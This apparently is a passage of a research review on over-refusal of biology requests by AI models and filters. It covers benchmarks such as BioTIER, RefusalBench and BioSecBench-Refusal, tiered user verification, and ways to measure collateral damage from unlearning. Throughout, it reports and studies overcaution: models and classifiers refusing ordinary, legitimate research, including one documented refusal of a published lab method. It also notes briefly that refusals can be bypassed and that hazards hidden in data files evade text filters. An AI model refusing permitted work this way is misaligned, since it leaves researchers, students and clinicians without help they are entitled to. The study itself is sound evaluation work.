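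The case for a wide margin, in which a model also refuses harmless requests close to dangerous ones, is strongest when one answer could contribute to a catastrophe and few people have a legitimate need for answers close to it. In ordinary cybersecurity, many people have such a need. Even for the most dangerous parts of biology, the developer should choose the margin deliberately and measure how many harmless requests the model refuses because of it. Careless training data can also make a model refuse more than its policy requires, without anyone having decided that the extra refusals are justified.

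### How this differs from unlearning spillover

Over-refusal and unlearning spillover have much the same cause. In both cases, training on harmless examples similar to the target can limit the damage but can also weaken the intended effect.

Refusals seem to spread further across subjects than the damage from unlearning does, though. Unlearning mostly harmed performance on subjects close to the target, while training a model to refuse political prompts made it also refuse questions about computer programs and figures of speech. One likely reason is that the same short reply is correct for every refused prompt, so a model can learn to give it without learning much about the prompt's subject.

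More importantly, refusal training leaves the knowledge in place, so a false refusal is easier to reverse. When Röttger and colleagues ran Llama 2 without its original system prompt, full refusals of safe prompts fell from 38% to 14% with no retraining. The user can also see that the model has refused and look elsewhere, whereas a model damaged by unlearning may give a wrong answer without warning. However, attackers can also get past refusals and reach the knowledge that remains.

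Because the model keeps its knowledge, its scores on general ability tests may not reveal that it has started refusing harmless requests. Kim and Kim's Llama model averaged 54.1% on six such tests when its training included refusal statements and 53.3% when it did not. The version trained with refusal statements answered 39% of XSTest's safe prompts, while the version trained without them answered 71%.

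## Refusal categories in deployed models: the case of biology

A biology question sent to a commercial model may never reach it. According to *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI all run filters that can block a request regardless of how the model would have responded. Many of these filters are safety classifiers. The user sees a refusal whether the provider's filter or the model caused it.

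A classifier's category has its own rules and training examples. If the model declines a harmless question, its refusal training has probably generalized too broadly. If the classifier blocks the question, the model might have answered it, and better refusal training would not help. The developer would have to redraw the classifier's category, which can take weeks but doesn't change the model's weights. The same model can therefore be more restricted in one product than in another.

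When a provider blocks a request, it is also impossible to see how the model would have responded. In tests by Wintermute and colleagues, OpenAI's filters blocked 40% of attempts to have GPT-5.5 carry out routine research tasks, and the model declined another 4%, or about 7% of the attempts that reached it. The model might have declined none, some or all of the blocked attempts, so its refusal rate without the filters could have been anywhere from 4% to 44%.

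### A deliberately broad category

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifier sent almost all biology questions to a weaker fallback model. The boundary Anthropic describes covers clearly harmful requests, dual-use requests and, deliberately, a "safety margin" of requests that are very likely harmless.

Anthropic's main reason is that, by its account, Fable 5 outperforms experts on some complex biological tasks and could give an attacker help that is unavailable anywhere else. Capable attackers also know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research, so a classifier that blocks only obvious hazards would miss it. Holding the model back until Anthropic had a more precise classifier would have delayed access by weeks or months for everyone, including people who never ask about biology.

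The fallback affects a small share of sessions overall but can affect most questions in biology. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* reports Anthropic's launch figure that the fallback occurred in under 5% of sessions. In a small test on seconds0.pages.dev, Fable 5's classifier blocked 43 of 120 ordinary exam questions. It blocked all 15 questions in high-school biology and 11 of 15 in virology, but none in mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. An older model, Opus 4.8, answered all 120. These results are about what one would expect from a category that covers nearly all of biology, though the test's pseudonymous author calls them a misfire. With only 15 questions per subject, the gap between high-school biology and virology could be due to chance.

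In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to exempt more harmless uses, retrained it, and reported about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks. Most of the benefit goes to patients, students and clinicians. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, and Anthropic said that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research.

### BioTIER: three sets of questions

An outsider can't judge a boundary like this without deciding which questions a model ought to answer. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, made that decision for 542 questions. They work at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Fifteen experts with PhDs wrote the questions, and each one needed agreement across three rounds of review. They fall into three sets:

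- **Catastrophe Avoidance (249 questions).** Narrow topics that could contribute to a catastrophe. Models should refuse these for everyone, except specially vetted people who test safeguards.
- **Biomedical dual-use research (149 questions).** Legitimate research methods with notable potential for misuse. Models should refuse these for the general public and answer verified researchers.
- **Related Biology (144 questions).** Ordinary biology, along with harmless questions about risky topics. Models should always answer these.

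The "refuse" score is the share of the first two sets that a model refuses, and the "permit" score is the share of the last set that it answers. The researchers asked each question ten times, and a jury of three small models judged whether each answer contained what the user had asked for. Warnings didn't affect the judgment, but a vague answer in place of the requested one counted as a refusal. Many of OpenAI's "safe-completions" would count as refusals by that standard.

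Across 52 models, refuse scores ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models had permit scores above 98%. The strictest models scored lower, with Sonnet 4.6 at 76.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 78.7%. The harmless questions they refused were mainly about risky topics. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* concludes that refusing legitimate science is a problem in only a minority of models.

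That conclusion may be too optimistic for researchers. The harmless questions are generally shorter and more conceptual than the high-risk ones, so a filter could separate the two partly by style. Working scientists' requests are often long and practical, like the questions that models should refuse. Much professional research would also fall into the dual-use set, where BioTIER counts a refusal as correct unless the user is verified.

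Strict models have gaps too. One theme, which Marshall and colleagues leave unnamed for safety, accounted for 42 to 45% of the high-risk questions that the four strictest models answered. Most of the 52 models answered every question on this theme. The four strictest models also blocked harmless questions, so making them stricter overall seems the wrong remedy. The gap probably exists because the developers' categories leave the theme out.

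### How quickly the line moves

Marshall and colleagues retested four models in July 2026, weeks after the first run. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refuse score had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its permit score had barely moved. Almost all of its refusals were now provider blocks, whereas none had been in the first run. Google had apparently added or tightened a filter, which was selective enough to do little measured harm. GPT-5.5's refuse score had fallen from 67.2% to 52.3%.

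SecureBio now repeats the test regularly. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that the permit score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 37.3% on October 29 to 56.7% on November 5, which means the model answered about 28 more of the 144 harmless questions. The refuse score stayed near 99%. SecureBio traced the change in the permit score to provider blocks. Anthropic's system card for its next release, published on November 9, describes continued work to reduce its classifiers' false positives.

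Even the improved score is far below the worst one from the summer. But Anthropic let through many more harmless questions with almost no measured loss of safety, which suggests that the part of the margin it removed added little protection, at least on this test. BioTIER's questions don't include jailbreaks or long conversations in which a user works up to a dangerous request, and a margin exists partly to stop those.

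Some developers report BioTIER scores themselves. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives its model a refuse score of 64.6%, second among the 13 models it compares.

### RefusalBench: the same task with a different protein

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) uses public lists to sort prompts into three tiers. It contains 47 groups of three prompts, and each group sets the same protein-design task for three proteins. The "benign" version uses a human protein with no biosecurity flags. The "borderline" version uses one from an organism that requires a high-containment laboratory or is on a World Health Organization priority list. The "dual-use" version uses a toxin or a protein from an organism under the tightest controls. Because the task stays the same, a difference in refusals within a group should come from the protein and its source.

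They tested 19 models in May 2026. Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6. Weidener and colleagues also calculated how well each model separates the outer tiers:

J = share of dual-use prompts refused − share of benign prompts refused.

A model that refuses everything scores 0, as does one that refuses nothing.

| Model | Benign refused | Borderline refused | Dual-use refused | J |
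|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 91.9% | 100% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.01 |

Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7, refusals of benign prompts more than doubled. The refusal rate for dual-use prompts was already 100%, so it could not rise. Weidener and colleagues describe this as more over-refusal with no gain in detecting harm. That is true of these prompts, but none of them disguise their purpose, so the result can't show whether Opus 4.7 was harder to trick.

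The dual-use prompts keep a legitimate research purpose. Designing a protein that binds to a toxin, for example, can be a step toward an antidote. A model that refuses all of these prompts gets full marks for that half of the formula for J, even if some of those refusals block useful medicine, so J is not a safety score. A separate set of 15 prompts, written without any legitimate purpose, better tests whether a model refuses clear harm. All four Anthropic models, GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.20 refused every one, while Mistral Large 3 refused one attempt in 75.

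The category that Anthropic's safeguards blocked seems to have depended on the skill as well as the organism. Among the benign prompts, the company's four models together refused 10% of those about predicting a human protein's structure and 84% of those about designing an enzyme, although the proteins were equally harmless. This fits the policy Anthropic later described for Fable 5, which blocks molecular design as such.

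Nearly all of these refusals (99.8%) cited safety policy as the reason. Weidener and colleagues take this uniformity as a sign of a filter with a few standard responses. They caution that their results describe a provider's whole service, not the model's weights.

### BioSecBench-Refusal: hazards hidden in the data

Wintermute and colleagues tested agents, which are models that use tools and files to carry out longer tasks. Their 61 "Routine" tasks come from published research. Their 46 "Red-Team" tasks are fictional and look like ordinary research, but each involves a hazard that an agent can find only by analysing the attached data. The researchers ran 16 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model its tools.

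Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the Routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the Red-Team tasks. Nearly every combination refused more of the legitimate research than of the concealed hazards, and most refusals were provider blocks. Anthropic's Opus models were the strictest on both sets.

The researchers attribute the higher refusal rate on legitimate work to surface wording. Routine tasks often contain words such as "pathogen", while the Red-Team tasks were written to avoid obvious warning terms. They also note that combinations which refused more of one set refused more of the other, with a correlation of 0.91. The correlation is weak support for their explanation, because a generally strict system would refuse more of both sets whatever triggered the refusals. The higher refusal rate on legitimate work is better evidence. A filter that screens mainly the text of a request is unlikely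 to catch a hazard in an attached file, however well its developer defines the category.

Asking an agent to judge a task before doing it may slightly improve detection, but it also produced many more false alarms. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of the Red-Team tasks when asked to judge them first, compared with 13% when simply told to do the work. GPT-5.5 also refused 20% of the Routine tasks when asked to judge them, compared with 4% when asked to carry them out. The gain in detection is uncertain because provider blocks left few cases to study.

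The figures also combine the effects of classifiers with those of a provider's other safeguards. *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, from LatchBio, which helped build the benchmark, acknowledges that it could not separate the two.

### Where the verdicts differ

The tests use different kinds of category, which explains much of their disagreement about what counts as over-refusal.

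| | BioTIER | RefusalBench | BioSecBench-Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What decides the tier | Experts' view of how much an answer could help misuse | Public lists of organisms and toxins | Whether the task comes from published research or hides an invented hazard |
| Form of request | Single questions | Protein-design tasks | Longer tasks, mostly with data files |
| Requests treated as legitimate | 144 harmless questions | 47 tasks on human proteins | 61 tasks from the literature |
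| Main weakness | Harmless questions are less practical than high-risk ones | A listed organism can be the subject of harmless work | Some routine tasks are themselves dual-use |

GPT-5.5 shows how much the choice matters. It answered about 98% or more of BioTIER's harmless questions, but refused 58% of the benign tasks in RefusalBench, and it or its filter refused 44% of the Routine tasks in BioSecBench-Refusal. A student asking textbook questions could therefore correctly call it permissive while a protein engineer correctly called it obstructive. Wintermute and colleagues say that their Routine tasks are not "perfectly safe", so a developer could reasonably choose to refuse some of them.

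The tests' results are more consistent on which companies are strict. Anthropic's models are at or near the strict end of all three, and Mistral Large 3 is permissive in both tests that included it. In both BioTIER and RefusalBench, Opus 4.7 refused more harmless requests than Opus 4.6.

Kimi K2.6 is the main exception. It refused more than nine in ten of the benign tasks in RefusalBench, but fewer than three in ten of BioTIER's high-risk questions. The kind of task may explain some of this difference. The route of access may also matter, because Weidener and colleagues reached many models through intermediary services, which can add their own filters. Readers can learn very little about a model from a single refusal rate unless they also know the questions, the date and the route of access.

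### What researchers complain about

Biologists who use these systems complain more about which requests are refused than about the fact that some are. Patrick Boyle said in May 2026, in LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, that his "daily experience is one of frustration" when using frontier AI for bioengineering. Boyle helped create BioSecBench-Refusal, so he is not neutral, but his own results support his complaint.

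Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick describe a better-documented case in *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026). In September they asked several models to research why a published laboratory method works. The method removes human cells from patient samples, which makes microbial DNA easier to detect. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 answered, and Quick, a molecular biologist, graded its report at 75%. The best reports from two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each earned 85%, and DeepSeek's cost five cents.

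This is one question, graded by the person who wrote it, and it predates the November change to Opus 5.5's filters, so the model might answer now. But the refusal did real, if small, harm to the researchers, and it is hard to see what it prevented when other models would explain the method for pennies. Constantinides and Quick also complain that the filters are erratic. In one week, Opus refused a test question about the structure of DNA but freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses.

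The same argument is more troubling for high-risk questions. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 questions that BioTIER says models should refuse, so an attacker refused by one model can try another. SecureBio estimates that open models trail closed ones by around four months. This weakens the case for blocking knowledge that open models already have. It doesn't defeat Anthropic's case, which rests on abilities that only the strongest models have. BioTIER also doesn't measure whether the permissive models' answers are correct or useful.

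### Different lines for different users

A single boundary has to treat a virologist and an anonymous stranger alike. In 2025, Wybitul proposed a system in which access depends on who the user is. Experts would divide a field into small pieces of knowledge, estimate how often people use each piece for good or harm, and match each group of pieces to a form of verification. In his example for pathogen biology, anyone could ask about basic facts, but users would need an identity check to ask about common gene-editing protocols and a biosafety certificate to ask about the surface proteins of viruses.

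Verification can only help legitimate users whose requests a system already refuses, because it gives them a way to get an answer. It need not reduce safety if the checks are strict enough. But it adds a burden to requests the system currently answers. Wybitul estimates that even a crude rule covering every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of requests. That average is reassuring for the provider, but less so for a virologist, because the rule could affect most of a day's work.

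The provider also has to enforce the categories. It could train separate models, give one model removable modules, or, as Anthropic has done, put a classifier with settings that vary by user in front of a single model. An earlier Anthropic safeguards report described some users whose answers the classifiers did not restrict, after staff had checked their organisation, its compliance with company policy and its information security.

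This became a product with Fable and Mythos. The current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out in November 2026 and still share one underlying model. Anyone can use Fable. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, life scientists can apply for Mythos through a verification programme, which also offers other Claude models with more permissive biology safeguards.

Mythos and Fable have the same weights, so a difference between their scores measures how much performance the safeguards remove. On a broad test of scientific work, Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable 74.6%. For designing proteins that bind to a target, Anthropic reports only the Mythos score, 85.1%, and explains that it shows Mythos results where Fable's safeguards intervene. As with unlearning, the loss is concentrated in a few subjects, so it barely changes a broad average.

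The vaccine researcher who wants advice on carrier viruses would benefit from this arrangement. Her question is about virology, so Fable would probably pass it to a weaker model, while a verified account might get her a full answer. She would give up some privacy, because Anthropic by default keeps data from Mythos for 30 days for safety monitoring. A student or a scientist at a small institution might struggle to qualify at all, and Wybitul warns that certificates that exist only in some countries would shut out legitimate researchers elsewhere.

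It is also easier to verify who someone is than what they intend. Marshall and colleagues list shared credentials and false identities among the risks. They would keep the Catastrophe Avoidance set closed even to verified researchers, and they recommend removing that material from the training data. Verification therefore narrows the boundary problem but doesn't remove it. Someone still has to decide whether a method belongs with the 149 questions or the 249, and a mistake could deny a qualified researcher an answer or give a dangerous one to someone with a stolen login.

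## Testing for damage near the boundary

A developer who removes a capability from a model chooses categories twice, first to decide what the model should lose and then to decide how to test what remains. The second choice determines which damage anyone sees. If the removal ruins the model's knowledge of immunology and the test doesn't score immunology separately, the developer will probably never notice the damage.

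### How a large exam hides a small subject

MMLU, the general exam in most of these experiments, has 14,042 questions in 57 subjects, according to EvalScope's *MMLU*. Only 166 of them are on virology. Suppose that a removal lowers a model's virology score by 30 points. The model gets about 50 more questions wrong, and its overall score falls by

30 × 166 / 14,042 ≈ 0.35 points.

If the developer averages the 57 subjects equally, the score falls by 30/57, or about 0.53 points. Either drop is easy to dismiss as noise. If the developer weights the average by question, a gain of just over three points in professional law, which has 1,534 questions, would cancel the loss.

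Looking at the virology score alone helps, but many of the questions are flawed. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had experts check 100 questions from each subject. In virology, 57 had errors, including 33 with the wrong official answer. The largest Llama 3.1 model scored 57% on all the virology questions and 93% on those without errors. If a removal reduced that model to guessing, its score would fall by 32 points on the full set and by 68 on the questions without errors, so the flawed questions would hide about half of the damage.

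### The subjects that *Deep Ignorance* set aside

O'Brien and colleagues partly avoided the dilution problem by dividing the exam. They treated school and college biology (454 questions) as harmless knowledge that their filtered models should keep, and put the 53 subjects they counted as unrelated to biology in a second group. They left virology and medical genetics (266 questions) out of both groups because these subjects overlap heavily with the hazard-related test, so a lower virology score might simply mean that the filter had worked.

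That is a good reason not to count every lost virology question as damage. But it doesn't show whether the filtered models lost only advanced virology or also the basics that a nurse needs. Sorting the 266 questions one by one would have helped answer this. The two subjects count towards the overall exam score but make up less than 2% of it.

Damage to medical knowledge would also be hard to see. The group without biology still includes anatomy, clinical knowledge, college medicine, professional medicine, nutrition and human ageing. These six subjects make up 1,374 of the group's 13,322 questions, so a ten-point fall in all six would lower the group's score by only about one point. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, counted the same six subjects as biology when they tried to make models unlearn the whole field. They would haveaimed for a collapse in anatomy that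 would appear in *Deep Ignorance* as a slight loss of general knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try to settle where acceptable knowledge ends, and that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests miss. They released both the filtered and unfiltered models, so other researchers can test for those effects.

The seven steps below would fill most of these gaps.

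### Step 1: List the protected neighbours before the removal

The developer writes down which subjects and tasks the model must keep and how far each score may fall. Without this list, the developer may be tempted to decide, after seeing the results, that the damaged subjects never mattered.

Some of the listed neighbours should stay out of the retain set, because otherwise a good score may show only that the method protected the examples it trained on. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried to remove facts about events such as the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster. They wrote 16 tiers of harmless questions at increasing distances from each event, and used the five most distant tiers only for testing.

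### Step 2: Sort the test questions by distance from the target

The average score over all harmless questions can be the same whether the damage is slight everywhere or severe next to the target. One method that Peleg and colleagues tested raised a small Llama model's general knowledge score from 86% to 88%. But on the nearest tier of questions, which covered other facts about the shuttle, such as the year of its first flight, the score fell from 44% to zero.

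Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, automated the sorting for hazard-related biology. They ranked Wikipedia articles by how similar their text was to each target topic, had a Claude model write questions about them, and calculated

damage at distance x = average of (score before − score after) over topics at distance x.

For one influenza virus, the ten nearest articles include articles on other influenza viruses. Rhinovirus, a cause of the common cold, comes between 50th and 100th, and herd immunity between 250th and 500th. All eight unlearning methods tested did the most damage near the target. The damage faded with distance for most of them, but two caused large losses at every distance. Earlier tests of the same eight methods on MMLU had shown little loss.

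Text similarity is only a rough guide to whether knowledge is related. When articles are ranked by their similarity to the one on Agent Orange, a herbicide used in war, the seventh-nearest is about the colour orange. Rinberg and colleagues asked people which of two topics was closer to a target. People agreed with the similarity ranking 85% to 97% of the time when one topic was very close and the other distant, but no more often than chance when both were distant. A developer should therefore group topics into a few broad bands by similarity to the target and have an expert check the nearest band.

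### Step 3: Add matched pairs and shared words

A method may remove everything about a topic, or everything containing certain words, when the developer wanted to remove only a harmful use. Pairs of harmful and harmless requests on the same topic, like those in *ConceptGuard*, can reveal this. The developer should count a pair as a success only if the model answers the harmless request and fails the harmful one. A model that answers half of all requests at random would then succeed on a quarter of the pairs, a clearly bad score, but it might look partly successful if the harmful and harmless requests were scored separately.

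Peleg and colleagues also included harmless questions that share only a word with the target, such as one about the depth of Challenger Deep, part of an ocean trench. Others share only the form of a target question, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres.

When Hu and colleagues inserted a term from the forget set into ordinary exam questions, RMU was more fragile than most other methods. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, ran a similar test with the term "SARS-CoV-2" and found RMU less fragile than the other methods. Accuracy fell by an average of 23% for RMU and two variants, and by 43% for six methods that train the model to disprefer the target text. The ranking evidently depends on the details of the test, so a developer needs to run this check on the actual model.

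### Step 4: Compare methods at equal forgetting

A method can appear gentle because it removed very little. *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (2024) points out that it is hard to say which of two methods is better when they differ in both removal and retention. Its solution is to mix the model's weights from before and after unlearning:

θ(α) = (1 − α) × θ_before + α × θ_after.

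Moving α from 0 to 1 takes the model gradually from its original state to the fully unlearned one. *GRU* (2025) uses such mixtures to compare how much each method makes the model forget when it keeps 85%, 90% or 95% of its retained ability. To compare damage, a developer can instead choose α for each method so that all the resulting models have the same score on the target, and then test the neighbours.

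The target score has to come from several kinds of question. After RMU, Peleg and colleagues' model gave only 4% of the Challenger facts when asked directly, down from 92%. But when a question stated the fact and asked which event it described, the model still answered correctly every time. If the developer had matched methods on the direct questions alone, they would have overestimated how much RMU made the model forget.

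### Step 5: Separate wrong answers from refusals

A model can fail a question because it doesn't know the answer, declines to give one, or produces broken text. Doshi and Stickland reported accuracy on all questions and, separately, on those the model answered. This table gives their results on hazard-related biology for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The last column is calculated from the other two.

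| Model | Correct, all questions | Correct, answered questions | Share answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71% | 71% | 100% |
| After LLMU (based on gradient ascent) | 3% | 59% | about 5% |
| After RMU | 11% | 30% | about 36% |

The LLMU model had mostly stopped answering, while the RMU model answered more often but did little better than guessing. The few questions that the LLMU model answered may have been easy, so the 59% doesn't prove that it still knew the rest. Both models returned to about 72% after further training on ordinary web pages, which is better evidence that the knowledge was still there.

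It is also useful to distinguish refusals from wrong answers when testing harmless topics close to the removed one. If a model refuses questions about vaccines, better refusal training might solve the problem, but if it answers them wrongly, the knowledge may be gone. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) measures refusals and answer quality separately on harmless tasks.

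### Step 6: Compare with a model that never learned the target

Some harmless knowledge would be weaker in any model that had never read about the target. A comparison model trained without that material makes it possible to divide the loss into two parts:

before − after = (before − never trained) + (never trained − after).

The first part comes from leaving the material out, and the second from the unlearning method. In the DUSK experiment with invented professors, RMU lowered the model's score by 24.6 points on facts that the removed document shared with others. Leaving the document out accounted for 0.3 of those points, and the method caused the other 24.3. Without the comparison, a developer might wrongly conclude that the two kinds of knowledge were inseparable.

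Training such a model is expensive, although O'Brien and colleagues have released a suitable pair of models for hazard-related biology. The comparison also depends on the filter's accuracy. If the filter removed too much harmless text, the first part of the loss will be too large and the unlearning method will look better than it is.

### Step 7: Test practical work as well as exam scores and loss

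Different measures can rank the same two methods in opposite orders. When Doshi and Stickland made the Llama model unlearn biology, its score on the rest of MMLU fell from 64.1% to 60.7% with LLMU and to 54.6% with RMU, so LLMU looks better on this measure. But perplexity on ordinary web text rose from 13.6 to 2,870 with LLMU and to only 38.6 with RMU. The LLMU model could still answer multiple-choice questions but had become very bad at predicting ordinary text.

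Written answers can reveal damage that multiple choice misses. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) tested a model that had been trained with RMU to unlearn hazard-related biology. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, had fallen only from 58.5% to 57.4%. But on 105 harmless questions built around words from the forget set, the average rating another model gave its answers fell from 7.8 to 4.5 out of 10. Almost half of the answers got the lowest score, which usually meant broken or incomplete text.

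Ko and colleagues also report a second set of questions, found by a program they had trained to search for questions the model would fail. On this set, 98.7% of the answers got the lowest score. This shows that the model fails some questions well outside the forget set, but it doesn't measure how often the model would fail in ordinary use.

A model that gives good written answers may still fail at practical tasks, so the developer could test those too. Tests for a clinic could check whether the model can explain a blood result or identify patients who should not receive a live vaccine. Tests for programmers could check whether code runs after the model repairs it.

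### A better average and a worse model for a doctor

In this invented example, two removals reduce a model's score on the target by the same amount. The developer then gives each resulting model 1,000 harmless questions, of which 900 are general, 50 are on clinical medicine and 50 are on immunology and vaccines.

| Questions | Before | Removal A | Removal B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 70% | 70% | 67% |
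| Clinical medicine | 70% | 60% | 68% |
| Immunology and vaccines | 70% | 36% | 64% |
| All 1,000 | 70% | 67.8% | 66.9% |
| Weighted for a medical user | 70% | 54.8% | 66.6% |

The last row is for a hypothetical medical user whose questions are 50% clinical, 30% on immunology and vaccines, and 20% general. Removal A has the better overall score, but this user loses 15 points under it, compared with about three under removal B. Removal A is better for a historian who asks only general questions.

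Every overall score contains weights like these, even if nobody chose them with users in mind. When a developer reports one MMLU score for all the questions, professional law counts more than nine times as much as virology because it has proportionally more questions.

### Who should choose the neighbours

Researchers often leave much of this choice to software. *RippleBench* used a measure of text similarity to determine which topics were close to the target. Ko and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to check whether harmless questions overlapped with the forget set. Using software is reasonable for a test with hundreds of thousands of questions, but a similarity score doesn't measure how much a hospital depends on a subject.

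The developer shouldn't choose the neighbouring tasks alone either, because a short list makes its removal look cleaner. Biosecurity experts know which knowledge would help an attacker, but they may not know what a vaccine laboratory does every day. People whose work is close to the target are better placed to propose the tasks and say how often they need them. But they have an interest in calling everything essential, so biosecurity experts should decide which of those tasks are too dangerous to protect. An outside evaluator could then run the test.

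Rinberg and colleagues warn that publishing a detailed map of the damage could help an attacker find nearby topics that the removal barely affected. To reduce this risk, a developer could publish the list of subjects, their weights and their scores, but share the questions closest to the hazard only with the evaluator.

### When a loss is intended

Some people would object that much of the loss near the boundary isn't damage. If a developer deliberately includes viral vectors in the target, as Li and colleagues did, a model that can no longer explain them is working as planned. Rinberg and colleagues add that some loss around a target is unavoidable. If a model can rebuild a capability from harmless pieces, as Barez and colleagues argue, removing it completely would mean removing some of those pieces too. Rinberg and colleagues also decline to say what a good damage curve looks like, because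 different uses call for different trade-offs.

Ko and colleagues build a version of the objection into their test. They count a failure as unintended only if the question is valid, the original model answered it well, the unlearned model answers it badly, and the forget set doesn't contain the answer. The last condition excludes many questions, because the forget set consisted of biology papers full of ordinary science. For example, if the papers define COVID-19, a model's failure to define it after unlearning doesn't count as unintended. Checks for validity and overlap reduced 1,000 candidate questions to the 105 in the test.

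The rule is useful for judging whether a method did what its examples specified. It is a poor way to judge whether the removal was worthwhile, because a developer could reduce the measured damage by adding more harmless text to the forget set. A vaccine researcher who can't get an answer is equally badly off whether or not the developer planned the loss.

The developer should therefore include intended losses in the total but report them separately from unplanned ones. A loss should count as intended only if the developer listed it before the removal and gave a reason.

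An intended loss may also be larger than it needs to be. Peleg and colleagues tested one method with two sets of training data. With the older set, the average score on harmless questions fell from 51.1% to 45.7%, and 12% of the target facts could still be recovered with some form of question. The other set marked the boundary more carefully, and included close neighbours and questions that shared only a word with the target. With that set, the score on harmless questions fell only to 49.1%, avoiding well over half of the original loss, and none of the target facts could be recovered.

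Facts about a shuttle disaster are probably easier to separate from related knowledge than hazardous virology is. Still, a developer who says that a loss in some subject was unavoidable should have tried to prevent it with training examples from that subject, and should publish the result.
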